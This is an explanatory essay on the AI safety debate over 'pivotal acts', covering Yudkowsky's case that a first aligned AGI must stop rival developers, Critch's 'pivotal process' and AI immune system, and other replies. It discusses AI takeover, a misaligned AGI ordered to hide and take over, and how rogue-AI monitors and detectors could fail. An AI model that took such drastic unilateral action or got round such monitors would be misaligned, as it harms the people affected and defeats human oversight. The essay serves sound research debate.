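# How the plan to use AI to stop rival developers was restated as existential security and defensive acceleration

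## Pivotal acts and the problem of the other developers

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of it deals with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Researchers in this area worry that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control of the world from humans or kill everyone.

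Alignment is the effort to build such systems so that they do what people want. An intent-aligned AI carries out its operators' instructions as they meant them, while a value-aligned AI acts on good values whoever owns it. The difference matters once several people own such systems, because an intent-aligned AI would obey a reckless owner as faithfully as a careful one. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to be intent-aligned, partly because obedience looks like the easier engineering target and partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power.

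If one developer builds an aligned AGI while several competitors are a few months behind with alignment methods that do not work, the world will soon have one safe system and several unsafe ones. Around 2022, some AI safety writers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the first developer of a safe and very capable AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. They called such a step a pivotal act. Between 2023 and 2026, much of the discussion shifted to other terms: defensive acceleration (speeding up technologies that favour defence), existential security (the philosopher Toby Ord's term for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low), and AI tools that help people make agreements or foresee what is coming. Whether these are different plans or the old plan in more acceptable words depends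 on what the old plan was and why its proponents thought nothing gentler would work.

### Why one safe AI is not enough

A toy formula makes the difficulty easier to see. Let N be the number of projects able to build a dangerous AI, p the chance that any one of them loses control of its AI in a given year, and h the chance that such a loss of control grows into a catastrophe for humanity. Then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p·h)^N

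The chance that a particular project causes a catastrophe this year is p·h, so the chance that none of the N projects does is (1 − p·h)^N, provided that their outcomes are independent. If N = 10, p = 5% and h = 50%, then p·h is 2.5%, the chance that all ten projects get through the year without causing a catastrophe is 0.975^10, or about 78%, and the yearly risk is about 22%. These values of N, p and h are invented. Nobody has measured any of the three, and the formula is useful only for showing how they combine.

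If one of the ten projects solves alignment completely, its own p drops to zero, but the yearly risk falls only from 22.4% to 20.4% because the other nine continue. If instead nine of the ten projects stop and the last one is no safer than before, the risk falls to 2.5%. If all ten continue just as carelessly but the world becomes much harder to damage, so that h is 10% instead of 50%, the risk is about 5%.

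| Case | N | p | h | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten projects | 10 | 5% | 50% | 22% | 92% |
| One of the ten becomes perfectly safe | 9 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Only one project left | 1 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Ten projects in a sturdier world | 10 | 5% | 10% | 5% | 39% |

The last column shows why people in this debate care so much about how long a dangerous situation lasts. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. Even a 5% yearly risk adds up to more than a one-in-three chance of catastrophe over a decade, so a plan that lowers the risk without ending the period only gives people more time to end it.

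For small values, the yearly risk is roughly N times p times h, so cutting any one of the three to a fifth has about the same effect. The case for reducing the number of developers, rather than p or h, therefore has to rest on beliefs about which of the three anyone can actually change.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, so the formula could overstate or understate the risk. If all ten projects copy the same flawed training method, they may all lose control in the same year, which makes bad years rarer and the average yearly risk lower than the formula implies. But ten projects racing each other probably take less care than one project without rivals, so p rises with N. A loss of control at one laboratory might frighten the others into caution, or it might leave them fighting a rogue system with weaker systems of their own.

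Researchers disagree about p itself. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to spend his career on it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, emphasizes a danger that p leaves out. He argues that superintelligence would confer great power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes its owner's control. On his account, ten projects with perfectly obedient AIs would still be ten sources of risk, so a fuller formula would need a term for what owners do on purpose.

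### What the term meant, and why its authors guarded it

The standard definition is in *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that hosts many of Yudkowsky's articles on alignment. It defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". That time scale excludes anything whose effects fade, such as curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market. Acts that qualify include raising human intelligence so far that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today, and using a limited AI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a while and with an acceptable amount of collateral damage. The article lists a unified world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case, and many later proposals look like a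 looser version of it.

Arbital describes "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one with a deliberately narrow definition because people have a motive to stretch it. Its example is a funder who worries that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and begins to offer grants for "AI safety". A researcher who wants a grant and a problem he knows he can finish writes about truck drivers losing their jobs to robotic vehicles. Challenged on the relevance, he replies that unemployment could slow growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile, and hostile countries would find an arms race harder to avoid. Each step may be sound, but unemployment among truckers is a small influence among the many things that affect relations between countries, and by the same reasoning almost any research would count. Without a narrow definition to exclude such work, according to the page, money meant for the extinction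 risk would end up paying for research that universities would have done anyway.

Arbital used to call any event that decided the long-run future "pivotal", whether an AI killed everyone or saved everyone. This made it hard to discuss questions such as how difficult pivotal acts are, because wrecking the world is probably much easier than rescuing it. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor rewrote the page to match how researchers had come to use the term. "Pivotal act" now means only a good event that overturns the existing situation and settles a win or makes one far more likely. The bad events are called "existential catastrophes".

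The narrower meaning is awkward to use because calling an action a pivotal act now implies that it turns out well, which nobody can know beforehand. A laboratory can intend to perform a pivotal act, but whether it has done so depends on what happens afterwards.

Arbital explains the threshold with a deck of cards. A few aces stand for superintelligences, and the many ordinary cards stand for lesser AI systems and other events. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. The dealer keeps turning cards until an ace comes up or some other card stops the game. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would matter enormously, for good or ill. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though play went on. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though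 the page calls the latter highly desirable. A long run of harmless cards does not change the aces still in the deck. Similarly, companies may well sell voice assistants for years before anyone builds a superintelligence, and this gives no protection against it.

The example of uploaded researchers best shows what the definition allows. An AI with strict limits on how it may model human minds can still build molecular machinery, and its operators have it make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so each lives through about 27 years in a calendar day. This does not save the world, because the fifty still have to solve alignment and may fail. But they no longer have to solve it while racing everyone else at equal speed, so Arbital counts the upload as pivotal.

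That act does not stop any rivals. It counts as pivotal because it changes the odds drastically, like the 90%-red card rather than the joker. A version of the idea narrower than the definition, covering only jokers, provoked most of the later argument.

One objection to the threshold itself is that a rule that ignores every measure worth one percentage point will also ignore a hundred such measures. In the toy formula, if ten separate defensive measures each remove 15% of the remaining h, the first lowers the yearly risk from 22% to about 19%, which is too small a change to count as overturning the game. All ten together lower h from 50% to just under 10% and the yearly risk to about 5%. The threshold is sensible for a funder who suspects the applicants of special pleading, but it is a poor rule for judging a portfolio unless one already believes that small improvements do not accumulate.

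### The argument that no weak pivotal act exists

On 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky explained his reasoning to Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, in an online conversation that MIRI organised and later published. He described a best case in which very few actors have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many others have code that would destroy the world if someone turned its intelligence up, so somebody must use the interval to prevent this. He added that if people could do so without superintelligence, they could do it now, and as far as he could tell, no act available now would work.

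Yudkowsky (2022) gave the fuller statement in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons for expecting disaster. He argues that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI, are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He reckons that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline, because weaker and weaker actors would become able to build the same thing. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he wrote that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology spread beyond such developers.

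Building a weak and harmless AI therefore achieves nothing by itself. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is also harmless, and owning one does not prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The first developer must use its AI for one very large act that does prevent this. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which self-replicating nanomachines find and melt the chips. He says he would not actually do this, because hunting down every chip in an open and complicated world would be needlessly hard to align, and some easier act would be better. But every act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society treats as fit for political discussion, and he expects them all to stay there. The GPU example is a stand-in that slightly overstates the power required, and it lets him discuss that power without recommending the act.

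His argument depends on the claim that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning no task that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous and that would also keep every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. If people or a weak AI could do such a task, someone could do it today. Nobody can, because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would stop them. The task therefore needs an AI that can find strategies its owners could not have found, and such an AI could also find strategies against its owners. As an example of a weak alternative, he describes a language model that improves public debate by posting well-informed arguments on social media, which he says would be "cool" but would stop nobody. He mentioned this only in passing in 2022, but it resembles some of what other writers would soon seriously propose.

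He gives two further reasons for not expecting ordinary engineering care to make the strong AI safe. The first is that abilities carry over from one task to another, so a system good at driving red cars can drive blue ones, and a system that can design nanomachines to destroy chips can design nanomachines for other purposes. The second is that developers cannot practice a pivotal act. Training usually requires enormous numbers of failed attempts, and a developer could not fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, partly because people would notice. He compares an AI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core that stays safe only as long as its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

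On Yudkowsky's view, the invented numbers in the toy formula are far too optimistic. He thinks a superintelligence built with present techniques would kill everyone with a probability close to 1, which puts p·h close to 1 for anyone who builds one. If p·h is 90%, a single unsafe project creates a yearly risk of 90%, and two create a risk of 99%. Cutting the number of unsafe projects from ten to two would therefore barely lower the risk. The belief that alignment is this difficult thus leads to the political conclusion that every unsafe project has to be stopped.

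### Does the argument hold?

Yudkowsky claims that AI always becomes capable enough to destroy its makers, if misaligned, before it becomes useful enough to end the acute risk period. His evidence is the dilemma above and the fact that nobody has found a counterexample.

The dilemma wrongly assumes that if people cannot do something today, it must require more intelligence than people have. People also fail because they have too few skilled workers, negotiate slowly, or cannot check whether the other side is keeping its word. States with air forces could destroy the world's leading chip factories this year without AI, but politics and the risk of war prevent it. If dangerous projects continue mostly because governments cannot agree or cannot verify compliance, then an AI no smarter than a good inspector or diplomat, but cheap and available in large numbers, might make the difference while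 still being fairly safe to run. In 2022 there was little evidence either way on whether such an AI could do this.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects anonymous personal opinions from eight members of the team on each item in Yudkowsky's list. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among those they disagreed with most. They accepted that someone must end the acute risk period but rejected the assumption that a few actors would do so through one discrete unilateral action. In three comments, members agreed that no weak pivotal act exists, each time with a proviso, for example that "pivotal act" means a discrete and powerful action that overturns the strategic situation. In a fourth, a member disagreed because there may be engineering solutions that do not require an AI with broad powers of its own, or at least do not require deploying one. Several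 thought that fairly narrow AI could help people cooperate, though two of them presented this as a problem still to be worked on. The team listed among its cruxes whether global cooperation is so hard that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

The claim is close to true by definition if "act" means a single action that prevents every other AGI. Whether a weak AI could help end the danger by some slower route is an open question. Yudkowsky needs the answer to be no, since otherwise a developer is not forced to build something lethal.

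Ngo suggested two candidates to Yudkowsky. The first was an AI that speeds up alignment research beyond what people can manage. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought both were more dangerous than engineering nanomachines, so one might as well do something else first. Ngo's second candidate was an AI that proves mathematical theorems far better than people do and has no goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky said that if proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach would somehow save the world, a shallow system with a vast memory and a deep search might do it safely. He was not sure, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. However, he knew of no way for theorems to save the world. On his account, then, powerful and fairly safe systems are conceivable, but the difficulty lies outside the AI, because even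 a very strong theorem prover would not shut down the other laboratories' computers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems may well disempower humanity, made the most thorough attack on the premise. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided. Christiano argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI can do, and by using up the easy opportunities, which he calls free energy, that a rogue system would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. None of these has to be decisive. In the toy formula, the research lowers p for every project that adopts it, and using up the easy opportunities lowers h. He also expects abilities to arrive gradually, with AI helping with alignment research well before it can overpower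 anyone, and he thinks people can check proposed solutions much more easily than they can invent them.

Christiano says that he states most of this without argument. His alternative also assumes that other developers will adopt the better methods once they exist, and that what remains of p after they do is small enough to accept. He grants that persuading the world not to build powerful AI would take international coordination of a kind that has often failed under easier conditions, and that COVID lowered his confidence that humanity responds well to such challenges. He replies to Yudkowsky that a success of ordinary policy would be historically unusual, but he still thinks it is more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is.

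### How much time would it buy?

If a developer did burn all the GPUs, the factories that make them would still stand, unless the nanomachines destroyed those too, and engineers would still know how to build more. Yudkowsky's own objection to voluntary restraint was that it only postpones the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stops completely worldwide. The same objection applies to a one-off act of destruction. It would only interrupt the acute risk period unless the AI kept watching for new GPUs and destroying them permanently, or somebody used the interval to make a lasting change.

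The toy numbers show how much depends on this. Begin with the ten projects that carry a 92% risk over ten years. An act that leaves one project for three years, after which all ten are back and no wiser, lowers the figure only to about 84%. If during those three years everyone learns enough to bring p down from 5% to 1%, the figure is about 35%. Most of the benefit comes from what people do with the time. (The uploaded researchers are an answer to precisely this need, and at 10,000 times normal speed even a short delay would be long enough for them.)

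The act is also dangerous in itself. Yudkowsky set a low standard for an aligned AI. He would accept a system that performs a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, though he added that anyone who got that far could probably reach 5% with slightly more effort. If the chance is taken to be 50%, such a disaster counts as the catastrophe, and success leaves one project for ten years, the total risk is about 61%, down from 92%. In the sturdier world, where h is 10%, the same gamble raises the ten-year risk from 39% to about 52%. Two people can therefore accept the same argument but disagree about whether to try, because one thinks the situation is nearly hopeless and the other thinks it is merely bad.

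Herd's essay considers the case where alignment turns out to be manageable but AI improves too slowly for the first AGI to make swarms of chip-melting machines. That AGI would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to make it. But if they do not, he argues, more and more owners will acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, until one of them orders his to hide, grow stronger and take over. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first wins.

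A commenter on the essay pointed out a tension between saying that the first attacker wins and saying that pivotal acts are very hard, since a winning first attack is itself a successful pivotal act. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be very difficult and bloody, and that the worst actor may be the one to perform it. His answer seems right as far as it goes. Someone who does not mind killing billions has more ways of stopping rivals than someone who does, so the option is least usable for the people one would want to have it.

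### Five questions

The plans that people have proposed for ending the acute risk period share much the same aim. They differ in their answers to these questions:

1. Who acts?
2. Do the people affected consent?
3. Which of N, p and h changes?
4. What must the AI be able to do, and what must people trust it with?
5. What happens to a developer who refuses?

In *AGI Ruin*, the pivotal act would be carried out by whoever has AGI while only one or a few actors have it. That would probably be a company, but it could be a government. Herd thinks a government is more likely than a company to attempt a pivotal act, and more likely to start a nuclear war by trying.

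One actor carries out a pivotal act unilaterally, without the consent of the people it affects. Yudkowsky in effect admits that they would refuse if asked when he says that every known candidate lies outside the Overton window. Christiano adds that a laboratory able to confiscate the world's computing power could also dictate whatever else it liked, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) accepts the goal but wants many institutions to reach it together.

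The pivotal act reduces N to one by force. It does not lower p for the developer who carries it out, and it concentrates that developer's risk in a single attempt, when its AI is operating at full power for the first time. Only Arbital's broader definition allows for acts that lower p, such as uploading the researchers.

To carry out a pivotal act, the AI must do engineering that no human team can do, in the real world, against opponents, and without practicing first. Its operators must trust a system that could kill everyone. They must also trust themselves to give it the right orders, because an intent-aligned system would carry out a different order just as well.

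The plan destroys a developer's chips even if the developer refuses to cooperate, which is its appeal to anyone who expects that at least one developer will always refuse. In a comment under Critch's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and asked what violence the gentler version would use against countries that would not submit their computers to monitoring. He had a point, and it applies to any plan that limits who may build AI. A plan that lowers h does not have to stop the developer who refuses, but it does have to keep working despite what that developer builds.

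## The 2022 dispute over a single developer acting alone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who left MIRI for academia around 2017, objected to pivotal acts on 19 April 2022, some weeks before Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he reports hearing dozens of people in and around effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career, argue that AI laboratories should shut down other laboratories by force because otherwise nobody would. Some were exaggerating for fun, and with others he could not tell, but at least a dozen meant it and said so when he pressed them.

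Critch's broad idea of force includes hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending out tiny robots that wreck hardware without directly hurting anyone, and generating mass media campaigns to get competitors closed down by legal means. It also includes demonstrating such powers and bargaining with competitors to stop "or else". He groups these together because they violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication.

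### The step Critch rejects

He sets out the argument in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to build weapons against other groups' hardware, such as nanomachines that attack GPUs or drones with small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) charges, which disable electronics.

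Critch agrees with the first step. He also agrees with the second, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". The change matters because it implies that somebody other than the laboratory could stop the dangerous projects. He rejects the third step. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and can demonstrate them to neutral but influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible or worrying. Those outsiders can then help to regulate AI, so the company does not have to do everything alone and at the last minute.

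Critch is right that the third step does not follow from the first two, which show only that somebody has to stop the other projects or make them safe. To conclude that the laboratory must do it, one also has to believe that nobody else will, and the people he was arguing with did believe that. One commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that calling it the United Nations' job doesn't help somebody who cannot get the United Nations to care. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful. But the commenter thought its advocates were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions, and were not committing a fallacy, which seems the better diagnosis.

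John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued the pessimists' side by asking how a demonstration by an AI company would lead the world's governments to block dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Reviewing *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* later, he conceded that events had somewhat weakened his argument. There was still no ban on AI capabilities research, and he did not expect one, but over the previous year the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping such work.

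*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* turns Wentworth's example into a proposal that campaigners first try to get gain-of-function research banned, and learn either what works or what stops them. Failure there would do less damage than a clumsy attempt to regulate AI, which could put the industry on guard, or give one political party a reputation as anti-AI and push the other to take the opposite side. The post also separates the question of whether governments can regulate AI from whether talk of pivotal acts does harm. The commenter who doubted the United Nations was pessimistic about regulation but agreed with Critch about talk of pivotal acts.

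Another commenter said that plans can trade technical ability against political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone with unlimited political power would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this, and replied that technical ability contributes more to acting alone for the general good, while political ability contributes more to preserving consent. The commenter also thought that shocks such as COVID do not make politicians smarter but may change their priorities, which lets people who have already prepared get things done quickly. If so, Critch's demonstrations would work best on officials who already have a draft regulation.

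### What it costs to intend the act

Most of Critch's April post is about how planning to shut down other laboratories affects a laboratory, even before it acts. He predicts that its staff will distrust neighbouring institutions, which will then not want to work with it. As the laboratory grows, its employees will know each other less well and start to suspect any new colleague who doubts the plan. If it obtains a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressed to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the laboratory down.

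He says competitors would also race harder, because a rival who means to win everything would take away their chance to try their own ideas about safety. They would become afraid too, partly for their physical safety, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. He expects both effects to make AI development more desperate and less careful. In his June post he adds that a chief executive who hires people willing to break into other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the executive.

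Some of these costs would remain even if the laboratory kept its plan secret or gave it a harmless name. The pressure to act rashly would remain, and distrust among the staff would probably get worse. The act itself would be just as dangerous, and Critch stresses that an AGI sent to invade other people's property might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners do not understand. Outside distrust, racing and fear would fade for as long as the secret held, though Critch expects staff turnover to expose it. These three harms are real, but they depend on what other people believe about the laboratory. It could therefore reduce them just by changing its vocabulary, and it could suffer them without having any such plan if rivals suspected one.

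Critch's complaint about ambiguous jokes is only about appearance. He worries that people who hear someone say a laboratory should "melt all the chip fabs" will be frightened if they do not realise the speaker is exaggerating. But his response to a comment on his wording suggests that he cared about more than impressions. He had written of "legitimate" global regulatory efforts, and a commenter objected that the word signals status and obscures the important point, which is that other people will notice a private laboratory trying to stop them and get angry. Critch called this his favourite feedback so far and changed the phrase to refer to a broader base of "consensual actors".

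He gives no example of a laboratory that took more risks out of fear of a rival's plan, so the size of these harms is a guess. The toy formula can at least show when they would matter. Suppose a laboratory's plan has a one in ten chance of working, success leaves a single project for ten years, and fear of the plan leads everyone to raise p from 5% to 7%. If h is 50%, the ten-year risk still falls slightly, from 92% to about 90%. If h is 10%, it rises from 39% to about 46%. The pessimist and the moderate should again reach different conclusions, this time before anyone has acted.

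One reader thought the laboratory's intentions would hardly matter. A laboratory with an AGI that does what it wants would ask the AGI what would work best, and a capable AGI would talk a reckless laboratory out of a pivotal act or a cautious one into it. Competitors can foresee this, so they should worry about what would work, not the laboratory's stated intentions. This argument covers only the period after AGI exists, but the harms Critch described begin years earlier, with hiring and with companies deciding whom to trust. It also assumes that the laboratory has already aligned its AGI, which is less likely if the laboratory is racing and cutting corners.

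### Idea A and Idea B

Critch accepts Idea A ("for 'Alright'"), that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware for emergencies, such as non-nuclear EMP devices that can be deployed widely and fast. He rejects Idea B ("for 'Bad'"), that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build them. He accepts A because disabling computers does far less damage than explosives or brainwashing campaigns, and he thinks this is the main reason well-meaning people arrive at B.

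One of his two examples of an emergency is an AGI that has leaked onto the internet, which most governments would probably be glad to see someone switch off. The other is an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. Disabling that nation's computers would be an attack on a state that has not agreed to it, no matter who did it. Idea A therefore takes the decision away from the company that is itself in the race, but could still involve force against people who refuse.

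Critch assigns the tools to "humanity", but humanity has no army or budget, so some ministry or alliance would have to hold them. Neighbouring countries could come to fear that body much as Critch expects companies to fear a laboratory that holds Idea B. There are still reasons to prefer a public body, since its AI projects, if it has any, need not depend on the tools, and it may answer to courts and voters. But public ownership would not remove the harms he lists.

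### The AI immune system

On 17 June 2022 Critch followed up with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's argument that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that any single act strong enough to end the danger is also unsafe. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that nobody should try to get the whole change out of one act by one person, company or AI. He thinks humanity should still aim for the change itself, which he calls a pivotal outcome, but reach it through many actions by many institutions, which he calls a pivotal process.

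Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear EMP emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. Critch says the system needs much more detail, and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make the world safe. He thinks a process is safer because it can proceed piece by piece instead of changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, because it does not alarm others about people planning to remake the world, and nobody has to staff a laboratory with people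 who "think like 'villains'", a phrase he takes from Wentworth. He does not predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether it would take superhuman AIs to rewrite everything so that nobody could hack it. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who objected, who would control the drones, and whether the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that proposals sound less scary when they are vague, and that nobody could judge whether Critch had a less scary one until Critch made it less vague.

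The commenter anonymousaisafety, who works on hardware and software systems, took up the first of these questions. Yudkowsky had mentioned Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting physical flaws in the chips. According to the commenter, it works only if the attacker knows exactly what hardware and software the target uses and can run code on it undisturbed, and in the eight years since its discovery nobody had seen it used outside research. Engineers can already build special-purpose machines, such as those in satellites, that accept no outside code and almost no outside messages. That half of the immune system may therefore not need superhuman help, at least for simple equipment.

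Detection is much harder, because a monitor has to read whatever traffic a suspect sends. The same commenter sketched a defence in which many machines would inspect traffic, and each could send only a fixed form of alert to a central supervisor that had no other outside connection. The machines would signal about a hundred times a second that they were still running, so that nobody could silently disable one. People would review every alert before the system responded. This design protects the monitors from tampering but does not specify what they should look for, and the commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour.

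Another participant pointed out that every way of building the detector has a flaw. An imprecise detector that reacts quickly would shut down everyone's computers, while an imprecise one that reacts slowly could miss a rogue AI. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to stay accurate on AI systems built after it was tested. Regular updates would solve that problem, but a rogue AI could then attack the people and software that supply them.

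False alarms are also serious when the response is physical destruction. If the system checks a billion computers once a day and wrongly flags one in a billion, it raises one false alarm a day. If one real rogue AI appears each year, only one alarm in 366 is genuine, and human reviewers who have seen hundreds of mistakes may dismiss it. Anonymousaisafety suspected that the emitters would in practice be chemical warheads, so firing one would resemble launching a missile, and asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected AI in China or Russia.

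### Does the example escape Yudkowsky's reply?

Part of Yudkowsky's objection does not apply, because he assumed a single world dictatorship in charge of the emitters, whereas Critch had described separate institutions installing them in separate places. A country that puts emitters on its own soil and aims them at its own data centres needs only its own citizens' permission. After OpenAI released GPT-5, *We should think about the pivotal act again* raised another problem for the older plan, which is that burned GPUs can be rebuilt. Rebuilding would not defeat an immune system, because the system keeps monitoring.

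But it does not deal with countries that refuse the emitters. If the emitters are used only in countries that accept them, a dangerous project can continue elsewhere. Deploying them everywhere would require someone to force them on unwilling countries, which Critch wanted to avoid. One commenter drew the same conclusion, taking Yudkowsky to mean that the immune system was not an example of a strategy inside the Overton window.

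If two of the ten projects in the toy formula are in countries that refuse to join, and the system lowers h from 50% to 10% for the other eight, the yearly risk is about 9%, compared with 22% without the system and 5% if every country joins. On those assumptions, a partial system is worth having. But on Yudkowsky's much higher estimate of p·h, the two projects outside the system are nearly enough to destroy the world by themselves.

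Rob Bensinger of MIRI saw a similar disagreement behind the word "safer". A laboratory that rules out pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may still become more likely overall. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on early COVID tests. The ban reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. He already expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and thought extra committees and approvals could leave the careful ones irrelevant or push them to cut corners. He also worried that having many steps and participants makes it harder to find the part a plan's success depends on, and to see whether it would fail. Another commenter, who was not hostile to Critch, said everyone can see how a world where nobody else has the hardware is safe from AGI, but nobody had described a comparably clear end state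 that a distributed process could reach.

Bensinger objected to making pivotal acts shameful to mention, though he was not against discussing processes, which he called "awesome". He argued that somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want careful people to have thought about it beforehand. In the thread under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he also gave an example of an act milder than burning every GPU. It resembles Arbital's uploaded researchers, except that the uploads would monitor AGI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property. A small group would still decide which projects may continue.

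The critic who answered Bensinger at greatest length thought the concept of a pivotal act excluded useful questions, such as which small shifts would add up to a different equilibrium. He traced the dispute to prior beliefs about whether AI progress comes in sharp turns and how likely disaster is by default, and put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at perhaps 2–5%. Bensinger rejected much of this account of his reasoning. He said he saw the act as the specific key that a specific lock needs, not as a desperate gamble. He then proposed a trade in which each side would publicly treat the other's approach as a serious option, even if it gave that approach only a 2–5% chance.

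### Vaccines and deterrence instead of shutdown

Critch and Yudkowsky both accept that one safe AGI is not enough if other projects continue. A commenter on the April post questioned this, suggesting that the leading project could use its safe AI to make people more resilient, for example by deploying vaccines when somebody releases a virus. It could deter attacks by promising to shut down any AI that actively tries to harm many people, which breaks fewer norms than shutting it down in advance. It could also help set up ways for rivals to trade, compromise and trust each other. Its advantages in research and in the market might also let it grow peacefully, and faster than the others.

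The commenter asked why anyone should assume that AI favours attack so heavily, and why deterrence and coordination could not keep the peace even if it did. He did not think the reply that offence often has the edge settled the matter, because a large enough lead can make up for a disadvantage. He also considered whether a misaligned AI could blackmail the aligned one. He thought a credible threat of retaliation might prevent this, surveillance might reveal the attempt, or an intelligent agent might have committed beforehand to refusing.

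He then noticed a weakness in his own case. Safety takes time and money, so a cautious project could start ahead and still lose its lead. If the safe project has three times the resources of its nearest rival but grows 50% a year while the rival doubles each year, the rival catches up in just under four years. The proposal therefore needs something to keep the careful project ahead, such as support from customers, investors or governments, and he said it was unclear whether this would make up for the slower growth. Deterrence also does not work against an attack that leaves nobody to retaliate, or against an owner who does not mind retaliation. Still, this plan differs from Critch's and Yudkowsky's because it lowers h without changing N. It also needs no one's permission, since it takes nothing from anyone who is not attacking.

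### Five answers for the pivotal process

Many states and companies would each carry out part of a pivotal process. Arbital's narrow definition, as *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* points out, excludes an event that is only one input among many. Installing emitters in one country is such an input. A funder who applied the definition strictly could therefore reject every part of the immune system while agreeing that the finished system would be pivotal.

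The participating institutions consent to Critch's process, but a country that refuses does not, and neither does the irresponsible nation in Idea A. The process is therefore less unilateral than a pivotal act, but not fully consensual. Participants can also back out, which protects against abuse but is a weakness if the emitters have to cover every place at once.

The term "pivotal process" describes how people divide the work, but it doesn't specify which of N, p and h changes. Two pivotal processes can therefore work in very different ways. The immune system lowers h because it acts after a rogue AI has appeared. Regulation that follows Critch's demonstrations could lower p by making developers more careful, or lower N by closing some of them down.

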